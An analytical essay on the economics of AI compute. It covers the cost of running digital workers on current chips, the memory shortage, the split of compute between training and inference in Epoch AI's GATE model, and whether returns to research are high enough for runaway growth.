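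The newer chip runs 41 times as many agents with only two and a half times the operations. Part of the difference comes from tuning. NVIDIA configured the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system and thinks that setup may have more room for improvement. Much of the rest comes from memory. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips must read the model's weights from memory for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 linked chips can read the weights once and use them for many users at once, so each additional user adds little to the cost until the rack is serving about 870 people. That threshold falls to about 130 users if each request carries 25,000 tokens of earlier text instead of 8,000.

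The compute that a digital worker needs therefore depends on how much text it has to keep in context. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI computing capacity, could produce 20 billion tokens per second from such a model if requests were short, but only 0.5 billion if each request contained 128,000 tokens. At 35 tokens per second for each user, they could serve 570 million simultaneous users with short requests or 14 million with long ones. An AI accountant that has to keep a client's whole file in context could therefore cost 40 times as much to run as one that answers short questions.

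An agent's use of compute can also differ greatly from a brain's because the two are good at different things. A pocket calculator multiplies far faster than a person while doing a tiny fraction of a brain's operations. At the other extreme, no amount of compute will replace a person on a task that an agent cannot finish however long it runs. The brain estimate averages over everything people do, whereas a benchmark of coding agents covers one kind of work, which AI companies have trained their models heavily to do.

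### The chips in use

Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's (*AI Chip Sales*). According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers. Those chips could perform about 10^22 operations per second, and dividing by Carlsmith's 10^15 gives 10 million. The estimate assumes that the software is as capable and as efficient as the brain, so that E is 1. If the software needed ten times as much computation, the same chips would support 1 million researchers. Carlsmith's range for c adds more uncertainty, since it would put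 the number anywhere between 100,000 and 1 billion. The estimate also counts each virtual researcher as one person, although software can work 8,760 hours a year and a full-time employee works about 2,000.

The stock of AI computing capacity is growing quickly, but more slowly than before. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The stock is the sum of past additions, so if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock must eventually grow at that rate too. Its latest yearly increase, 2.6-fold, is already close. At that pace, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become about 50 million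 by the end of 2026. Growth has been uneven across suppliers. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You) reports that shipments of Google's own chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Counting only operations understates the recent growth in digital workers, because newer chips also have faster memory and better connections. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* accounts for both and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold.

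Spending will limit how long the stock of AI chips can keep growing this fast. Epoch AI puts investment in AI chips and data centres at almost $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of world output. Suppose the stock grows by 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, to 50 million, and that spending then stays flat while chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. The stock would grow by 39 million in 2027, 51 million in 2028 and 66 million in 2029. Its growth rate would fall from 150% in 2026 to 78%, 57% and 47% in the next three years, and would eventually approach 30%. For the stock to keep growing much faster than that, investment would have to take an ever larger share of world output, or output itself would have to grow much faster.

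### How fast computing gets cheaper

The economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2007 that computing performance had improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold since people did sums by hand, depending on the measure. He found that the trend changed sharply around the Second World War. The lower figure is about 41 doublings. If nearly all of them came in the sixty years after the war, performance doubled about every 18 months.

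AI chips have improved by 30% a year, which means a doubling every 2.6 years. This is slower than the two-year doubling that Forethought estimates and that Hanson assumed in 2001. In Hanson's model, the slower improvement would reduce growth after the transition from 45% a year to 35%.

Software has improved faster than chips. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which found that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. If Hanson's model included this trend as well as the falling price of chips, growth would be about 110% a year for as long as both trends lasted. The model has no term for these software gains, so its best-known result may be too low for AI that runs on ordinary chips.

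Prices have fallen faster than cheaper chips and a yearly halving would together suggest. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given capability has recently fallen very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months.

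Several changes contributed to these falls. Companies train small models on the answers of large ones, so a cheap model can do what recently took an expensive one. They also train models to reason more briefly. Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises output per chip by 60% to 100%.

Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because small models trained in this way tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar work. There is probably also a minimum size for a competent agent.

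Ord raises a different objection, that recent gains in ability came largely from letting models reason for longer, which users pay for every time. Ord estimates that companies would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, a kind of training, to match the gain from 100 times as much computation during use. If so, the most capable model could remain expensive to run no matter how quickly older abilities became cheap. Epoch AI replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin and that training methods have improved since. The disagreement matters less for growth models, because a digital worker only has to match a human worker, and that standard is fixed. Even if Ord is right and the first digital accountants are expensive, later ones could be cheap within a few years.

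### The yearly cost of a worker

Comparing the cost of a digital worker with a wage requires converting the price of a chip into a yearly cost. The owner gives up interest on the purchase price, and the chip loses value through wear and, as in Hanson's user cost, through falling prices. If chips become 30% more cost-effective in a year, the price of a given capacity falls by 23%.

The table applies this to an H100 that costs $30,000, plus $20,000 for the chip's share of servers, cables and buildings. The other assumptions are 8% interest, wear and breakdowns of 10% a year, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips alone.

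| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Interest on the chip | $2,400 |
| Wear and breakdowns of the chip | $3,000 |
| Fall in the chip's price | $6,900 |
| Interest and wear on servers and buildings | $3,600 |
| Electricity | $1,000 |
| Total | $16,900 |

OpenAI's spending provides a rough check on this estimate. It spent a reported $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity rose from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI used about 900,000 on average and paid about $17,800 a year for each. The close agreement with the estimate is partly luck, since OpenAI's bill includes its suppliers' profits and much of its capacity consists of newer chips.

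The largest cost in the table is the fall in the chip's price. Rapid progress therefore makes a chip more expensive to own this year, because it lowers the price of next year's chips. Electricity is a small part of the total.

A chip that is on all year runs for 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee works, so the cost of one person's yearly hours is $16,900 divided by 4.4, or about $3,800. This figure depends almost entirely on c.

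| Compute needed while working (operations per second) | H100 chips | Cost of one person's yearly hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $39 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $3,900 |
| 2 × 10^16 | 20 | $77,000 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $385,000 |

If software were as efficient as the brain, a digital worker would cost about a twentieth of an $80,000 salary on Carlsmith's central estimate, and almost five times that salary at the top of the range. The cost would equal the salary at about 2 × 10^16 operations per second. These figures assume that the chips are always busy. If they were idle half the time, every cost in the table would double.

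Measured agents also look cheap by this method. If an H200 costs as much to own as an H100, it could run an agent day and night for about $12,000 a year. If a GB300 costs three times as much to own, an agent on it costs about $900 a year, so an $80,000 salary would pay for about 90 of them. However, an agent that runs all year may not do as much work as a person does in a year.

Company spending roughly indicates how much AI people use at work. Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, or $75,000 over a year of 250 working days. Meta's 85,000 employees used about 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 1 million output tokens a day per employee, which would cost between $3,000 and $15,000 a year at the prices it uses for Apple. These employees are still working, so the money pays for AI that assists them rather than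 replaces them. Still, the spending shows that companies will pay for far more computation per person than one agent on a new chip uses.

Compute can account for less than half of what an agent costs. Suppose each attempt at a task uses $10 of compute and succeeds half the time, and a person earning $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check the result. A finished task takes two attempts on average and costs $50, of which $30 pays the checker. Halving the price of compute would lower the total to $40, and a tenfold fall would lower it only to $32. If the agent could reliably detect its own failures, no one would need to check its work, and the total would fall to $20 even if it still failed half the time.

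### The memory shortage

All these costs assume that AI companies' demand doesn't affect chip prices, but the companies now buy so much hardware that they can push prices up. In 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%. The yearly cost above assumes that this price falls in line with the cost of computing, which would have meant a 23% drop. A chip that rented for $16,900 a year before the increase would now rent for $22,000 instead of $13,000.

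Memory was one of the main causes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by the special memory that sits beside the processor and the advanced packaging that joins the two, not by the processors themselves. The shortage spread to ordinary computers, whose memory comes from the same manufacturers. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, shows the price of one common type of memory rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

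AI companies can get more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, but not for long. Suppose they already use half of the world's memory. Taking the other half would only double their supply, which is less than one year's growth at the current rate. After that, more memory for AI has to come from new factories or from using less memory for each worker. The shortage is an early sign that Hanson's rate of price decline might not last in an economy full of machine workers.

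TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Alderson expects shortages to ease in 2028, when many new factories open. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. These growth rates cannot both continue at a constant price. Anthropic has already cut some users' quotas at busy hours, and Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models while the largest models go to the most valuable work.

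Digital workers have kept getting cheaper despite the shortage. If chip rents rise by 30% in a year while the computation needed for a job halves, the job costs 35% less. Rents would have to double every year to cancel a yearly halving in computation. High rents also mean that existing chips earn more than they cost, which gives investors a reason to build more. But if rents had kept falling by 23% a year, a worker's cost would fall by 62% a year. After two years of rising rents, a worker would therefore cost almost three times as much as the earlier trend implied.

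### Evidence on how fast the cost will fall

Plausible estimates of how fast the cost of a digital worker might fall differ widely. A digital worker that costs $1 million a year today would cost less than an $80,000 salary in a little over a year if costs fell tenfold a year. If costs fell by 23% a year, the rate from cheaper chips alone, it would take about ten years.

The most useful evidence would be the full cost of finishing the same set of real jobs each year, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work. Most published figures give only the price of tokens or the cost of reaching a benchmark score. If the full cost of jobs fell as fast as these figures, software would be driving down the price of labour, and the supply of chips would matter less. If it fell much more slowly, that would mean small models had become good at tests without becoming good at work,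 or that checking had become the main expense. The jobs would have to stay private, as they do in Artificial Analysis' test, so that companies could not train their models on them.

Separating hardware gains from software gains requires running an old model on new chips and a new model on old ones. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives a cost per token up to 35 times lower for Rubin, the company's next generation of chips, than for the GB300. That figure is for the most favourable case. If ordinary workloads gained as much, a trend of 30% a year would look badly out of date. Testing both generations at several speeds, with equally careful tuning, would give a typical figure.

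Chip rents after 2028 will also help show whether the shortage is temporary. If rents resume their earlier decline once the new memory factories open, the shortage was a normal delay for a fast-growing industry. If they stay high despite several years of heavy investment, the supply of compute responds only weakly to price, and models in which computers get steadily cheaper while machines take over the economy are too optimistic.

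## Dividing compute between training models and running workers

The cost of a digital worker depends partly on how an economy divides its compute between training and inference. Using more compute for inference adds workers immediately, while using it for training produces a better model, so that each worker can do more or needs less hardware. A company pays to train a model only once, however many copies it runs.

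### A formula for the trade-off

Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, worked out what this implies for output. Let T be the compute spent on training a model and I the compute spent on running it. They make two assumptions:

- With a given model, output is proportional to I, because twice as many copies do twice as much work.
- If T falls by a factor of x, output stays the same provided that I rises by a factor of x^c.

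The exponent c determines how much more inference compute a model needs to make up for having less training compute. (In the previous section, c stood for the compute that one worker needs.) A model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times as much inference compute to do the same work if c is 1, and a hundred times as much if c is 2.

The formula follows from cutting T all the way down to one unit. To keep output the same, I has to rise to I × T^c. Any combination of T and I therefore produces as much as one unit of training with I × T^c units of inference. Since output is proportional to inference compute,

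output = constant × I × T^c

If total compute, Q = T + I, is fixed, the best split between training (T) and running workers (I) is the one at which one more unit of compute would add the same output in either use. Adding 1% to I raises output by 1%, and adding 1% to T raises it by c%, so the best split satisfies 1/I = c/T, or T = cI. Training's share of the total is then c/(1 + c). If total compute doubles and the split stays the same, T and I both double, so output is multiplied by 2^(1+c).

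| c | Best share for training | Output after compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.8 times as large |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times as large |
| 2 | 67% | 8 times as large |

Small mistakes in the split lower output only slightly. If c is 1, giving training 40% of compute instead of 50% lowers output by 4%, but giving it 10% lowers output by 64%.

The same rule tells a company how to meet a fixed demand with the least compute. In an example from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If c is 1, it could use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, cutting the total from 101 units to 20. Either use should exceed the other more than tenfold only if c is below 0.1 or above 10. At the time of that analysis, OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year,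 and companies trained leading models on about 10 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so training and inference did use similar amounts of compute.

### Chips that make chips

Increasing returns of this kind can make growth run away without any new ideas. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, AI makes only chips, all of which go back into use, and nothing wears out. Half the chips train the model and half make more chips. With K for the number of chips, q for the share in training and T for all the training so far,

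change in K per period = (1 − q) × K × T^c

change in T per period = q × K

When c = 1 and K and T both start at 1, the equations have an exact solution. The table compares this solution with an economy that uses every chip for production and never improves its model.

| Period | Chips, half of them training | Chips, none training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 399 | 20 |
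| 3.14 | infinite | 23 |

The economy that trains has fewer chips for a little over two periods. After that, its better model more than makes up for the chips it kept out of production. For any c above zero, the number of chips becomes infinite in finite time, but later when c is smaller.

Erdil and Besiroglu call this a toy model and acknowledge that it assumes the price of AI output does not fall as output grows. They also expect the trade-off to end eventually, because every product takes some minimum amount of computation. For example, a model needs at least one operation to write a token, however long it was trained.

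Such an endpoint changes the result a great deal. If training stopped helping once T reached ten times its starting level, all the chips could then go into production, and their number would grow ten times as fast as in the economy that never trained. But that rate would stay constant, so the growth would be exponential and the number of chips would never become infinite.

### How far the trade-off extends

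Companies can trade training compute for inference compute in several ways. The table uses the ranges that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson collected in 2023, as Epoch AI reports them. Dividing one range by the other, with both measured on a logarithmic scale, gives the implied c for each technique.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute | Implied c |
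|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 |
| Removing weights that matter little | 10-fold | 10-fold | 1 |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1 |
| Making many attempts, if checking them is expensive | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.5 |
| Making many attempts, if checking them is cheap | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2 |

How much extra compute a model must use when running to make up for less training depends on the task. A weakly trained model can solve a programming problem by making a huge number of attempts if an automatic test picks out the correct one, but this approach doesn't work for legal advice if a lawyer has to read every attempt.

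Most of these ranges are short, but increasing returns need only a short range at any one time. Suppose that c is 1 and that the trade-off works only while T is between half and twice I. A company starts with one unit of each. It doubles I, which doubles output. It then doubles T and halves I, which leaves output unchanged. Then it doubles I again. It now has two units of each and four times the original output, and T never left the permitted range. The company can repeat these steps until more training no longer helps with the work.

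### How GATE divides compute

The formula covers one model and one product. Epoch AI's GATE model applies the same trade-off to a whole economy, with human workers, ordinary capital and many tasks, ranging from easy to hard.

GATE measures compute in effective operations, which are actual operations multiplied by software efficiency. Better software improves every chip already in use, while hardware advances apply only to chips companies buy later.

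Training determines which tasks AI can do. The largest training run at the start of 2025 counts as 5 × 10^25 effective operations. Extra inference can stretch a model beyond its training:

capability = T × b^(1/c)

Here b is the ratio of a task's inference compute to the normal amount. By default b can go up to 100,000 and c is 2, so extra inference compute can raise capability at most 316-fold. The share of tasks AI can do rises steadily with the logarithm of capability.

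| Capability in effective operations | Share of tasks that AI can do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^30.5 | 10% |
| 10^32.5 | 40% |
| 10^34.5 | 70% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% |

With the maximum stretch, the starting model reaches 1.6 × 10^28, so training has to grow about 200-fold before AI can do anything new. The requirement for full automation comes from comparisons with the brain and evolution, and it is very uncertain. Users of the growth model can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

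Inference determines how many workers there are at each task:

digital workers = inference compute for the task / compute that one worker needs

By default, a worker doing the easiest task needs 10^15 effective operations a year, based on early programs that read printed characters. A worker doing the hardest task needs 10^24, about 30 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. At 2025 software efficiency, one H100 chip could run about 30 million workers on the easiest task, but running one worker on the hardest task would take about 30 chips.

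These requirements apply only if the model has enough training for the task. If it has too little, the compute per worker rises by

(training that the task calls for / training that the model has)^c

A task 40% of the way along the list calls for a training run of 10^32.5 operations and about 4 × 10^18 operations per worker each year. An economy that devotes 10^22 operations a year to the task can run 2,500 workers if its model has had that much training. With a tenth of the training, it can run only 25 workers, and with a thousandth it can run none, because the task would need more than the maximum stretch.

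In GATE, while a model is too small for a task, the number of workers is proportional to I × T^c, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Once the model is large enough, further training doesn't help with that task but makes harder ones possible. The chip-making example leaves out this limit on how much training helps with a task.

An imaginary planner makes all the choices to maximise people's welfare from consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, ordinary capital, and research on hardware and software. The planner also divides compute among training and each automated task, and assigns people to the remaining tasks. Expanding the chip stock quickly costs disproportionately more, and 30% of chips wear out each year.

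### Results and what drives them

With the default settings, the best plan is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and growth reaches 23% a year in 2027. Epoch AI itself considers that growth rate extremely unlikely. Actual investment in AI chips and data centres is still below $1 trillion a year.

The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let machines do the work that earns most of that money. Reaching it even one year sooner can justify enormous spending. The default planner has no uncertainty about the technology, which would weaken the case for investing this much.

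Growth also speeds up early because tasks that still need people hold output back less than one might expect. Tasks in GATE are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. The table uses GATE's production function to show how much output could rise if every automated task had unlimited digital workers and ordinary capital stayed fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Rise in output if people move to other tasks | Rise in output if they cannot |
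|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 3.1-fold | 2-fold |
| 70% | 7.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 90% | 45-fold | 10-fold |

The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. If the automated share rose from 30% to 50% in three years and people moved freely, this alone would make output grow by about 20% a year. If the same rise took fifteen years, it would add less than 4% a year.

Epoch AI tested three changes that should slow growth. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. In the second, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. In the third, people who lose a task to AI never find another. With all three changes, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first change hardly affects investment in 2025, but adding the second lowers it from 24%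 of world output to about 15%.

Epoch AI takes the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It also acknowledges that investors may know of obstacles that GATE omits, such as future regulation, taxes on AI profits or the cost of robots. The second explanation deserves more weight, because GATE's figure for investment, which anyone can check, is off by a factor of more than ten. The gap also makes GATE's dates unreliable, since larger investment pays for larger training runs and so makes automation arrive sooner. The link between the share of tasks automated and the growth rate depends less on the level of investment, so it is the more useful result.

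### Criticisms of GATE

The economist Ben Golub praised GATE in a review for Epoch AI, especially for separating hardware from software, but asked for a clearer justification of the trade-off between training and inference. The largest models usually cost the most per token, so more training can make a worker cheaper only if a larger model needs far fewer tokens to finish a job. GATE doesn't include the number of tokens a job takes.

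Golub also disliked the phrase "labour accumulation". Companies accumulate chips and software, while the workers are active programs that someone can switch on and off. The GATE paper calls the phrase a metaphor, and changing it would not affect the equations.

A more serious objection is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is fixed in GATE. Golub expects the relation between people and AI to change as AI improves. For example, programs that once assisted experienced staff may begin to supervise them. New tasks for people may also appear. Either change could alter the results in the table above.

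Epoch AI lists further limitations:

- Technology outside AI never improves, which makes the results too cautious.
- Training needs no data, although suitable text is running short and data on physical work are expensive to collect.
- Physical and mental tasks differ only in their place on the list.
- There are no competing companies, and no wages or interest rates to compare with real ones.
- A single measure of effective compute treats an innovation that makes old abilities cheaper like one that makes new abilities possible.

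Delays in moving data between chips may also make training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 actual operations impractical. Full automation in GATE requires 10^36.5 effective operations. If software reached its default ceiling of 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency, and extra inference compute raised the model's capability as much as possible, the run would still need about 10^30 actual operations. That is within the range where Epoch AI expects these delays to become a problem, so GATE's default path to full automation may require a new way of training.

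Other critics disagree about the direction of GATE's error. According to Epoch AI, sceptics object that the model leaves out the slow spread of technology, the difficulty of robotics and the market power of AI companies, while some AI researchers object that it does not allow for software rapidly improving itself.

### What AI companies do

OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly equally between research and development (R&D) and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 a larger share went to R&D. Under the formula, an equal split is best if c is 1.

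The training runs that produce released models use less than half of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
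| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest goes to experiments, generating training data and models the company never releases. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, an expectation that fits MiniMax but not Z.ai.

If final runs also took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, OpenAI spent ten times as much on inference as on final runs, and the formula gives a c of 0.1. If all R&D compute counts as training, c is 1. The right value is probably in between, because generating data for a model to learn from is a form of training, while experiments look for better methods and their value depends on the returns to research. These are also shares of spending, and final runs have a higher share of actual operations because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

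The inference figure is also uncertain, because cloud companies such as Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's models too. OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind those sales before 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the estimates follow each company's own accounting. Including that computing would raise the inference share above one half.

Newer figures from Anthropic's accounts give only an upper limit on the cost of serving customers. The company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to the research firm Sacra. In the third quarter, revenue was 1.72 times that spending, so serving customers cost at most 58% of revenue. The share was lower if any of that spending went to research and training.

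Companies can change how they split compute between training models and running workers from year to year, and they are buying enough compute for the choice to matter. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic plans to spend hundreds of billions, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

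Competition also wastes some of the gain from training once. At the end of 2025, five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, with between 0.6 and 1.7 million each. If c is 1, each company's output is proportional to the square of its compute. Pooling their chips to train and run one model would then produce 4.5 times as much as five separate models. GATE's planner trains a single best model for everyone, so it leaves out this loss. The real loss is smaller than this calculation implies, because companies learn from one another's models.

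Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. If the other four divided their compute as OpenAI did, R&D at the five took less than a quarter of the world total.

### Measuring the exchange rate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares benchmark results for models with different amounts of training. Models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models with a tenth of that training used 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many. The paper puts c at roughly 1.4, but these figures make it about 1.2.

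Even 1.2 is probably too high because, as Golub pointed out, each token usually takes more computation on a larger model. By a common rule of thumb, a model with ten times the training compute is about three times as large, so it needs about three times as much computation per token. That would lower c to about 0.7. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which narrows the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many weights per token. At that ratio, c would be about 1.

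| c | Best share for training | Output after compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41% | 3.2 times as large |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times as large |
| 1.4 | 58% | 5.3 times as large |

Increasing returns are substantial at all three values, but GATE's default of 2 looks high. Lowering it would affect more than the speed of growth in GATE. With c at 1, the same 100,000-fold increase in inference would multiply a model's capability by 100,000 instead of 316, so the 2025 model could immediately do new tasks. Workers at those tasks would be extremely expensive at first, so few of the tasks would be worth automating.

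The comparison has other weaknesses. Models with more training tend to be newer and use better methods, which may account for some of the tokens they save. The exchange rate also differs between tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token improved the larger gpt-oss model's score five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens.

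Companies already use extra compute in training so that models need less compute to run, but they may be approaching the limit of this trade-off. New models shrink by about 42% a year relative to the size that would minimize training compute. There is probably a size below which a model cannot learn rare and difficult tasks, however much data it is trained on. Once models reach that size, companies will need another technique to keep reducing inference compute by training more.

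A developer could measure c much better by training a family of models with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Each model would attempt the same real jobs, and the developer would record how many operations it needed to reach a fixed success rate. If ten times as much training compute cut the operations per job by a factor of ten, c would be 1 for that kind of work. The two gpt-oss models come close to this experiment, but two models are too few to find where the trade-off ends.

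For growth over decades, the point at which more training stops producing gains could matter more than c. If c is 1 and the gains stop after a 100-fold increase in training, each chip running workers becomes 100 times as productive. If c is 0.7 but the gains continue up to a 10,000-fold increase, each chip becomes about 630 times as productive.

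## Whether returns to research are high enough for runaway growth

Extra training compute can improve digital workers without new ideas, but only up to a point. Further gains depend on the returns to research, λ/β, which are lower the faster ideas get harder to find. If machines take over only research, growth runs away only if this ratio exceeds one. The same threshold applies to software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. If machines can also do all production work, any positive ratio is enough.

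Economists estimate the ratio from two growth rates. If R is research effort,

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which gives

λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

If technology improves by 2% a year while research effort grows by 6%, the ratio of λ to β is one third. Trammell and Korinek point out that this method cannot distinguish high values of both λ and β from low values of both. A ratio of one third is consistent with a λ of 1 or a λ of 0.1. If machines did research and the number of researchers rose a thousandfold, progress would at first be a thousand times as fast with a λ of 1, but only twice as fast with a λ of 0.1.

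### Estimates for the economy and for single industries

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated that the ratio of productivity growth to growth in research effort was about one third for the economy as a whole.

Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research, so headcounts overstate the growth of research effort. Correcting for this, they estimated the ratio at about three fifths. Research by AI would avoid the problem, because a company can copy its best model. At a ratio of three fifths and with the population growing by 1% a year, automating all research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.6% to 1.5% a year, a much larger gain than at a ratio of one third.

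Machines might also get higher returns from research than people do. Trammell and Korinek note that a larger research budget could buy one large, well-connected system instead of more separate brains, which would raise λ. A large model might be able to consider more ideas together than a person can, which would lower β. Both effects are speculative, but they are reasons not to treat estimates based on human researchers as an upper limit.

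The estimate of about 5 for semiconductors comes from comparing chip efficiency, which doubled about every 18 months, with the research workforce, which grew a fifth as fast. It does not account for spillovers from other industries, such as advances in optics and chemistry. If half of the progress came from spillovers, the return to the industry's own research would be 2.5, and if four fifths did, it would be 1. Automating chip research alone would not speed up the other fields. The economy-wide estimate is less affected by spillovers because it counts research in every industry.

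Estimates for AI software are much closer to one, so a small omission can change whether returns appear high enough for runaway growth. Eth and Davidson's 2025 review found that the computation needed halved each year, slightly outpacing growth in the number of AI researchers, which implies a ratio above one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 to 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, and most of their ranges include one.

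Much of the disagreement is about how fast software efficiency improves. The table divides five estimates of that rate by the growth of research effort, measured in two ways. The first measure counts only staff at leading AI companies and has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The second also counts the compute they use for experiments and has grown about 3.2-fold a year. The first four estimates come from Tadepalli, and the last comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

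| Evidence on software efficiency | Gain per year | Returns, counting staff | Returns, counting staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Only improvements that work equally well at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
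| All stages of developing a language model | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The very low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed only 2.6-fold. Most of the rest came from methods that help more in larger training runs, so progress might slow sharply if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found different ones.

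### Can more researchers replace experiments?

If an AI company's software improved quickly, the company could soon have far more AI researchers but no more chips for testing their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of labour and compute for experiments. They assume that AI researchers can fully replace human ones and that the number of AI researchers rises with software efficiency. In this model, whether progress runs away depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute.

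| Elasticity between labour and experiment compute | Condition for runaway progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ/β is above 1 divided by labour's share of research |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find, not harder |

If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is exactly one, the returns to research needed for runaway growth rise from 1 to 3. If the elasticity is below one and compute is fixed, even unlimited researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling.

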